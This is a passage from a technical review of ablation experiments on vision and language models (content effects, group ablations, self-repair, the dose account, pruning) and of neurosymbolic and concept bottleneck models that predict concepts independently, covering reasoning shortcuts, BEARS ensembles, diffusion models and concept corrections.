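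R = √[(sum of C² over blocks, corrected for noise) / (sum of damage² over blocks)].

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Largest C, ignoring sign | Blocks with a significant C | Content share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
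| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

Content clearly matters more in the two transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, than in MambaVision in absolute terms. But Kousar and Zia caution that ablating MambaVision's blocks does little damage, and a block whose ablation causes a drop of 0.1 points can't have a content effect of a whole point. Relative to the damage, MambaVision's content effect is comparable to Swin-T's and far below DeiT-Small's.

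The gap between DeiT-Small and Swin-T depends heavily on their first blocks. Ablating DeiT-Small's first block lowers performance by 1.4 points, but the null lowers it by 10.1, so the largest "content effect" in the study comes from a null that did much more damage than the ablation. Ablating Swin-T's first block does a lot of damage with little content effect, which lowers Swin-T's share. Without these two blocks, the published figures give shares of about 0.46 for DeiT-Small and 0.43 for Swin-T. MambaVision-T is still lower, MambaVision-S is about the same, and the estimate for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

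The damage in MambaVision-T depended strongly on where the disturbance entered. For disturbances of equal size relative to the residual stream, disturbing one attention block lowered performance by 0.58 points, while disturbing one Mamba block lowered it by 0.08. The Mamba blocks always come first within a stage, so this comparison can't separate the effect of block type from that of position.

Content mattered more on some corrupted images than on clean ones. With added noise, ablating the first Mamba block lowered performance by 4.1 points more than its null did. So the near-equality on clean images doesn't mean that the blocks compute nothing useful.

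### Removing groups and pairs of blocks

Removing all the blocks of one type at once had a very different effect from removing them individually. The next table compares the resulting damage, in percentage points, with the sum of the effects of removing each block alone.

| Model and blocks removed | Sum of single ablations | All removed together | Ratio | Ratio for aligned nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
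| T, 6 Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| T, 6 attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| S, 7 Mamba | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| S, 5 attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| B, 8 Mamba | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| B, 7 attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

The nulls in the last column are "aligned" because all the blocks in a stage use the same permutation. To see why this matters, let δ₁ and δ₂ be two disturbances to one layer and H the curvature of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives). To second order, the interaction, or damage beyond the sum, is

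δ₁ᵀ H δ₂.

*FAIR-Pruner* (2025), a method for removing units from a network, similarly describes interactions within a layer through the higher derivatives of the loss. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the interaction between two disturbances is proportional to their dot product, δ₁ · δ₂. The effects of perpendicular disturbances then add, while those of disturbances in the same direction compound. Permuting the blocks separately would destroy any alignment between them, but a shared permutation preserves every dot product.

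Real group ablations compounded much more than aligned nulls in all six cases. In MambaVision-T, the single effects summed to nearly the same amount for the real ablations and the nulls, so the difference comes from removing the blocks together. A group of blocks evidently contributes something that single ablations don't measure. The result doesn't show whether the blocks are redundant or compensate for each other, and later layers may also amplify disturbances in the directions the real blocks use.

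The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs in MambaVision-T and found significant interactions in nine. In each of the nine, ablating both blocks did more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. Six were pairs of attention blocks and three were pairs of Mamba blocks, while none of the 36 mixed pairs interacted significantly. Seven of the nine were direct neighbors. Two neighboring pairs of different types showed no significant interaction. This suggests that being neighbors is not enough, though two pairs are little evidence.

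The researchers ran nulls for the four strongest pairs, all of them attention blocks. Nulls with separate permutations hardly interacted, but aligned nulls reproduced most of the compounding. Only one pair clearly exceeded its aligned null. Removing both of its blocks lowered performance by 3.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the sum of their separate effects, and content accounted for 0.84 points of the excess.

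Mamba's input-dependent weights also mattered more across all blocks together than in a single block. Fixing them at average values in one block reduced performance by at most 0.23 points. Removing only their dependence on the image, in all Mamba blocks at once, caused 20% to 32% as much loss as ablating those blocks entirely. The same procedure destroyed a Mamba language model's ability to copy a sequence, so the procedure can detect when a model depends strongly on these weights.

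### Self-repair and the dose account

Kousar and Zia call the group effect "compensation", but they did not measure whether the remaining blocks change their behavior when others are removed. Most evidence that components do this comes from language models, where researchers call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the predicted word. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and MLP layers that normally suppress the predicted word suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the word's lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain the effect.

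In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between words. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. If an ablation reduces that length from 10 to 9, normalization makes everything that remains 11% larger, even though no later component has taken over the lost function.

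Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is a response already present in the intact model, and that how much of it researchers see depends on how far the ablation pushes an activation. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. For a statement on which such a neuron's activation is a, and a partner statement on which it is a′, they define the dose of setting it to v as

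λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal activation, 0 halfway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 at its activation on the partner statement. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2. If the activations are 5 and 4, setting it to zero gives a dose of −9. The same ablation can therefore move a neuron slightly or far beyond its values on the two statements.

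They then measured how much later parts of the network supported the correct answer at each dose. Within the natural range from −1 to 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so their support for the answer grew as the neuron's signal weakened. Many of these "counterweights" opposed the answer in the intact model, so weakening the neuron only reduced their opposition. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91).

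The compensating network described earlier behaves similarly. Its later component computes b = ReLU(1 − a), so b already rises to 0.5 when a falls to 0.5. Someone who only set a to zero might think that b stays off until a is removed completely.

This account explains self-repair differently, but ablating a component still lowers the output by less than the component's own contribution. The evidence for it is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and a known circuit in GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads they could test fit the law. They chose the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may not be such a large majority among other directions.

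Some of this reasoning carries over to vision. Vision transformers and MambaVision also have a residual stream that an ablation can push far from its usual values. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove, without assuming that the inputs are words, that the interaction between a component and the activations that bypass it is at most the product of the two changes and the greatest curvature between them.

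No one has tested whether vision models have counterweights or respond linearly. An experimenter could take matched photographs with and without a headlight, gradually shift a block's output from its value for one photograph to its value for the other, and record how the outputs of later blocks change. The MambaVision study varied the direction of the disturbance but did not vary its size gradually.

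### Pruning and ranking components

Developers prune networks by removing components that seem unimportant, often after ranking them by ablating each one alone. Tomar (2026) tested this in *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* on the 32 vision blocks of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Skipping block 28 alone lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. Skipping a second, third and fourth block that had also looked safe increased the drop to 0.95, 2.97 and then 3.72 points.

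Tomar then compared the ranking with an evolutionary search that tests whole sets of blocks. The search samples only some sets, since there are 10.5 million ways to skip eight of 32 blocks. The full model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With eight blocks skipped, accuracy was 75.9% for the set found by the search, 72.4% for the blocks ranked least important, and 47.0% on average for random sets. Single ablations are therefore quite informative, but they miss some of the interactions between blocks. The search's advantage is probably slightly overstated, because Tomar chose its final set using the same questions he used to measure accuracy.

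Searches with different random starts found sets of four blocks that overlapped little, so there was no single set of unimportant blocks. Whether a block is safe to remove can depend on which other blocks are removed with it.

Kousar and Zia suggest comparing each effect with a size-matched null before pruning. Whether this helps depends on whether the network is retrained afterwards. Without retraining, the developer needs to know the total damage, whatever its cause. Retraining may repair damage that comes only from the disturbance, so the information a component carried should then matter more. When Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers in VGG-19, one round of retraining brought top-5 accuracy back to within a percentage point of its original level. The damage before retraining was therefore a poor guide to how well the network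 could perform without those filters.

The null is essential for explaining a network. Ablating the attention block that ranks first in MambaVision-T causes a drop of 1.13 points, but the drop for its null is 1.29 points, so the block's high rank is little evidence of what it computes.

Substitutes require a different measurement. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, first remove a set S of components known to matter and then score every other component u by

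growth = size of u's effect with S missing − size of u's effect in the intact network.

In both networks in the first table, removing b alone does nothing, but b scores 1 when S contains a. In GPT-2, three attention heads normally help complete a sentence with the right name, and eight others serve as backups. Ranking heads by growth identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model alone. The method needs only a few runs per candidate, but it requires knowing S in advance.

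Removing one component at a time and re-ranking the rest would also reveal many substitutes, but it can miss components that are safe to remove only together. If one block adds 5 to an activation and a later block subtracts 5, removing either one alone may ruin the prediction, but removing both changes nothing. Removing more components can also do less damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 lowered the correct name's lead by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by roughly 4.7.

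## Perception models that predict concepts independently

Ablation experiments test whether the parts of a trained network act independently, but some perception models have independence built into their design. These models first predict concepts that people can name, such as "red light on" or "pedestrian ahead", and then compute the final answer from those concepts. Neurosymbolic predictors compute the answer with fixed rules or a program, and usually train only on final answers. Concept bottleneck models learn how to compute the answer, and usually train on both concept labels and final answers. Most models of both kinds predict each concept's probability separately, which treats the concepts as conditionally independent given the image.

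### The product form and the semantic loss

If a model predicts concepts independently, its joint prediction p(c | x) for the concepts c in an image x is the product of its predictions for each concept. For n yes-or-no concepts, the network outputs only n numbers. To represent every possible joint prediction, it would need one number for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of concepts. CUB, a collection of bird photographs often used to test such models, has 112 concepts, so the network outputs 112 numbers instead of about 5 × 10³³.

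Concepts that are correlated across a dataset can still be conditionally independent given the image. Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too, but a clear photograph shows whether each is black. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the concepts fails only when an image leaves several concepts uncertain and knowing one would change the prediction for another.

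Neurosymbolic predictors usually learn concepts indirectly, through a rule. The model adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that satisfy the rule, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the total:

loss = −log p(rule holds | x).

The semantic loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model's predicted concepts satisfy a rule. In BDD-OIA, a driving task, a model sees a dashcam image and predicts which actions are safe, and one rule is that the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the correct answer is "stop", a model that predicts the two concepts independently and gives each a probability of 0.5 satisfies the rule with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, for a loss of 0.29. Raising either probability to 1 reduces the loss to zero, even if that concept is not in the image.

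### The traffic-light rule

In their 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues show what the product form costs with a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. For an independent model,

p(rule holds) = 1 − p(red) · p(green).

The loss is zero only if p(red) or p(green) is zero. Training therefore pushes the model to rule out one of the lamps, even if the image gives no evidence about which one is off.

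The gradient also increases differences that no evidence supports. The derivative of the loss with respect to p(red) is p(green) / (1 − p(red) · p(green)), and the derivative with respect to p(green) has the same denominator but p(red) as its numerator. If the untrained network happens to output 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green, the derivatives are 0.53 for red and 0.79 for green, so training lowers the probability of green faster.

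A joint model, with one number for each of the four combinations, only has to set the probability of "both on" to zero. It can divide the rest in any way among red only, green only and neither. When van Krieken and colleagues minimized the loss from many starting points, the independent models all ended with one lamp ruled out, as the formula predicts. The joint models reached a wider range of predictions, but most of these were also close to certainty, even though joint models can express uncertainty.

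### Which independent predictions satisfy a rule

The same paper generalizes this result, proving that an independent prediction satisfies a rule with certainty if and only if the concepts it is certain about (probability 0 or 1) guarantee the rule, whatever the values of the others. Logicians call such a set of fixed values an implicant. The condition is necessary because an independent model gives some probability to every combination of values for the uncertain concepts, so every combination must satisfy the rule.

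For the traffic light, "red is off" and "green is off" are both implicants. Stricter rules allow less uncertainty. If at most one of ten lamps can be on, an independent model must assign nine particular lamps zero probability of being on, because any two lamps with nonzero probabilities could both be on.

The theorem also describes the shape of the solution set. If we plot p(red) against p(green) in a square, the solutions for the traffic light are the two edges where one probability is zero, which meet at the corner where both lamps are off. For the XOR rule, which requires exactly one of two concepts to be true, the only solutions are two opposite corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model at one corner can't reach the other without passing through predictions that violate the rule. Halfway along the straight line between them, the rule holds with a probability of 0.5.

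MNIST Addition, a standard test in which a model sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum, also has isolated solutions. For a sum of 3, they are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The loss for joint models is convex, so their solutions form one connected set. These results apply to the space of predicted probabilities and don't directly describe the space of network weights, where training takes place and the loss is rarely convex for any model.

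Defenders of the product form reply that one can condition an independent prediction on the rule. If the red and green lamps each have a 0.5 probability of being on, discarding the case where both are on leaves each of the other three cases with a probability of one third, a distribution that no independent model can express directly. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but point out that it doesn't help with training. The semantic loss rewards a model for satisfying the rule before any conditioning, so training still pushes the model toward ruling out one lamp.

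### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can satisfy its rules perfectly and still get the concepts wrong, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. In the driving task, a model that labels every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could become dangerous. If engineers reuse the concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for people, the vehicle could drive into a pedestrian.

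When the training data can't rule out a shortcut, the best a model can do is be uncertain between the possible readings. In their 2025 paper on shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues tested whether independent models can do this. Their task, XOR MNIST, shows two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label says whether they differ. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still always gets the correct label. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, but 11 swapped the digits.

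The table shows four possible predictions for a picture of a 0 followed by a 1.

| Prediction | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped digits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even split between these two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent, 50% for each digit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The third row is the appropriate answer when a model can't determine which reading is right. It gives each digit a probability of 50%, but an independent model with those probabilities produces the fourth row and gets the label right only half the time. To predict the label reliably, an independent model has to produce one of the first two rows.

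Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that an independent model can be uncertain between readings without losing accuracy on the label only if the readings agree on some concepts and include every combination of the rest. For instance, if the label depends only on the first of two concepts, the model can be certain about the first and give the second a probability of 50%. The label in such a task effectively identifies the first concept and provides no information about the second, so the researchers consider the task of little practical use.

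### The dispute over negative examples

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that the traffic-light analysis leaves out half of the semantic loss, which in its original form also uses negative examples (images that break the rule). They built a traffic light from two handwritten digits, with 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one, and trained an independent model on pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it. The model learned to read both digits almost perfectly without seeing a label for either one.

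Without the negative examples, the model predicted "both off" for every picture, including those with both lamps on. This prediction always satisfies the rule. A joint model could make it too, so independence is not the only possible cause of such failures.

The joint model in their experiment did worse than the independent one even with negative examples. It had four outputs, one for each combination, and a single output got most of the probability for all three allowed combinations. The loss only requires the three probabilities to add up to 1, so whichever output starts with the highest probability tends to end up with most of it. The independent model avoids this because it has to interpret a lamp the same way in every combination.

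Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task contains no shortcut. A picture that breaks the rule must show two 1s, so marking it as a violation effectively labels both digits. Once the model recognizes a 1, it learns what a 0 looks like from the allowed pictures that contain a 1. The XOR MNIST training data also include both labels, but nothing distinguishes the correct digits from the swapped ones. Missing negative examples therefore can't explain the 11 wrong runs.

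They then compared three kinds of model on both tasks. The autoregressive model predicts one digit, then predicts the other given the first. The "even-split" loss rewards a model for spreading its probability equally over all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is always 100% confident but right 45% of the time has an error of 55%.

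| Model and loss | Traffic light: digits correct | Traffic light: calibration error | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2% | 55.0% |
| Joint, semantic loss | 69.3% | 29.7% | 45.0% |
| Joint, even-split loss | 75.7% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55.0% |
| Autoregressive, even-split loss | 88.8% | 15.0% | 10.2% |

All five predicted the labels almost perfectly on both tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive model can handle both tasks, but it needed a different loss for each. With the semantic loss, it predicted digits accurately on the traffic light task but was badly overconfident on XOR. The even-split loss greatly reduced the overconfidence but made the model uncertain about traffic lights whose state the data determine. A developer who doesn't know whether a task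 contains a shortcut would not know which loss to choose.

Whether the original traffic-light analysis applies in practice depends on the data. If a rule describes how the world works, ordinary photographs will contain no violations to learn from. Researchers often use the semantic loss to add such a rule to training on unlabeled images. But Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that the rule then only supplements ordinary training on labeled images, which may supply the missing information about the concepts.

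They also argue that independence doesn't limit what neurosymbolic systems can express. For example, DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural predictions with logical rules, can represent any distribution. A programmer could have the network make one three-way choice between "red", "green" and "neither", and derive both lamps' states from it. The lamps would then be dependent even though the program's basic random choices are independent. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but observe that a programmer has to add the extra choices, and that the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack them.

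Marra and colleagues (November 2026) describe independence as a modeling choice that neurosymbolic AI does not require, a position that both sides could accept. In their view, the results on uncertainty and shortcuts hold for models that impose the product form, but not for the whole field.

### Ensembles that disagree about concepts

One remedy keeps the independent models but averages several of them. In XOR MNIST, averaging a model that reads the digits correctly with one that swaps them gives the even split that neither could express alone. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train such an ensemble one member at a time. They reward each new member for predicting the correct labels and for predicting different concepts from the earlier members. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that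 averaging then raises uncertainty only for the concepts on which the members disagree. If one member calls pedestrians red lights and another calls red lights pedestrians, the average is uncertain about both but still confident about green lights.

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on MNIST-Half, a version of MNIST Addition in which the training sums determine only what a 0 looks like. BEARS reduced the calibration error of DeepProbLog's concepts from 69% to 37%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members were not trained to find different readings that fit the rules, reduced it only to 64%. On the BDD-OIA driving images, BEARS reduced the error from 84% to 58%.

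BEARS doesn't make the concepts much more accurate. On MNIST-Half, about 43% were correct with or without it. But people can use its uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts to label. In a task with simple colored shapes, labeling 50 objects with high uncertainty under BEARS raised concept accuracy above 90%. Accuracy was around 75% when the objects were chosen at random or by a single model's uncertainty.

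Training time grows in proportion to the number of members, though 5 to 10 were enough in these experiments. Van Krieken and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of independent models needed to represent every allowed mixture grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

### Predicting concepts in several steps

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use the product form repeatedly instead. Their model starts with all concepts hidden. It predicts each one independently, reveals some of the predictions, and then predicts the remaining concepts given the image and the revealed ones. In XOR MNIST, it could reveal the first digit as a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and then choose the opposite value for the second digit. Each step is independent, but the result is the even split. This works only if the two digits appear in different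 steps, because concepts revealed together are still drawn independently.

The next table compares this model with DeepProbLog in its usual independent form and with BEARS applied to DeepProbLog. MNIST-Even-Odd is another version of MNIST Addition, in which shortcuts affect every digit. F1 combines missed and false detections into one score, where 100 is best.

| | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion |
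|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concepts correct | 43% | 43% | 71% |
| MNIST-Half, calibration error | 69% | 37% | 5% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concepts correct | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, calibration error | 81% | 29% | 3% |
| BDD-OIA, F1 for concepts | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| BDD-OIA, calibration error | 39% | 16% | 19% |
| BDD-OIA, F1 for actions | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |

On the digits, diffusion is far ahead. On the driving images, the only real photographs in the comparison, it is about level with BEARS. (The driving figures are not comparable with those of Marconato and colleagues, who report a calibration error of 84% for DeepProbLog itself.)

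The digit results also depend on how training rewards uncertainty. The version in the table rewards it only among combinations that fit the label. A version that rewarded uncertainty among all combinations got 79% of the MNIST-Half concepts right, but its calibration error was 38%, no better than that of BEARS. The labels can't determine any digit except 0, so the gain in concept accuracy must come from something else, such as the way the model learns.

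A third test required the model to find the path with the lowest total weight across a picture of a map. The model predicts each cell's weight, and a standard algorithm computes the path. On maps of 30 × 30 cells, diffusion found the correct path 97.4% of the time, while the best method that predicted the same kind of weights independently reached 80.9%. A method that predicted a single continuous weight per cell, without probabilities, reached 93.7%. Much of the difference between methods may therefore come from how they train.

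### Corrections in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models learn from images with concept labels, so they are less prone to shortcuts. Their training loss adds a penalty for wrong concepts to the penalty for a wrong final answer:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · (sum over j of −log p(cⱼ | x)),

where y is the correct answer and λ sets the weight of the concepts. The final answer depends on the image only through the concepts, so a user who notices a wrong concept can correct it and get a new answer.

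Under the product form, a correction changes nothing else:

p(other concepts | x, corrected concept) = p(other concepts | x).

In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler. If a user tells the model that the bird's main color is yellow, the probability of a yellow crown should rise, but in a standard model it stays the same, so the user has to correct each related concept separately.

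Their model gives every concept a score, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability, and treats the scores as jointly normal with a learned covariance. Suppose the scores for "main color yellow" and "yellow crown" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1, and a correlation of 0.8. When the user confirms that the main color is yellow, the model raises that concept's score by 2.58, the most that a 99% confidence region allows. The mean score for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, to 1.56. At the mean scores, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 38% to 83%.

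The size of that first push comes from the confidence region and not from the rules of probability. Park proposes a model whose updates are exact. It mixes K independent models, which he calls latent classes:

p(c | x) = π₁ · p₁(c | x) + … + π_K · p_K(c | x),

where each p_k is a product and the weights π add up to 1. In his example, earrings and necklaces tend to appear together because both are typical of people who have dressed up. Within the dressed-up class, seeing earrings says nothing more about the necklace.

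Suppose a face has an even chance of being dressed up, and earrings and a necklace each have a probability of 0.75 in that class and 0.25 in the other. The probability of a necklace starts at 50%. If a user confirms the earrings, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the dressed-up class to 0.75, and the probability of a necklace becomes 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, Park corrected the concepts that each model predicted with the least certainty. After five corrections, his model classified 96.9% of the images correctly, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for an independent one. Before any corrections, his model's accuracy was 72.4% and the independent model's was 67.3%, so most of its advantage over the independent model came from the corrections. On two datasets of small everyday images, the stochastic model's accuracy fell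 after the first few corrections, while Park's model improved steadily.

Park also added latent classes to a different bottleneck model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, and changed nothing else. The model's accuracy on CUB, averaged over all numbers of corrections, rose from 87.5% to 99.3%. This supports his view that the dependence between concepts causes the gain.

However, CUB is an unusually favorable test. Researchers give all photographs of a species the same 112 concept labels, so the data contain at most 200 combinations, and a few correct answers rule out most of them. On CIFAR-100, where the concepts vary between images of the same class, Park's model averaged 51.0% over all numbers of corrections and the independent model averaged 45.2%.

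*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes other bottleneck models that link the concepts through a causal graph or a joint energy function. The order in which concepts are corrected also affects how many corrections are needed. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a result in which correcting well-chosen concepts halved the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when concepts were chosen at random.

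### When independence is harmless

According to Van Krieken and colleagues, the product form can express the correct prediction when the image determines every concept and the concepts determine the label. A partly blocked view may not determine every concept. For the model to learn the correct prediction, the training data must also rule out shortcuts, either through the rules and labels or through direct concept labels.

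MNIST Addition with long numbers meets all of these requirements, and modeling dependence brought no clear benefit there. With two 15-digit numbers, the diffusion model got the whole sum right 77.3% of the time and an independent method 76.8%. With 4-digit numbers, the diffusion model scored 92.5% and the independent method 92.6%.

Independence can also be harmless when an image is unclear, if the final score is additive. For a score w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, the expected value is

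w₀ + w₁ · p(c₁ | x) + w₂ · p(c₂ | x),

however strongly the concepts depend on each other. Only the separate probabilities have to be right. A rule that requires both concepts doesn't have this property, because the product of two correct probabilities can still be wrong, as it was for the two lamps seen through glare.

Every run on XOR MNIST had high accuracy on the final labels, so that accuracy can't show whether a model has avoided shortcuts. Training the same model several times is a better check, because if runs assign different concepts to the same image, the data allow more than one reading. Agreement between runs is less conclusive, as the small effect of ordinary ensembles on MNIST-Half suggests. A small set of images with concept labels tests the concepts directly, and on XOR MNIST a single labeled digit would distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one.
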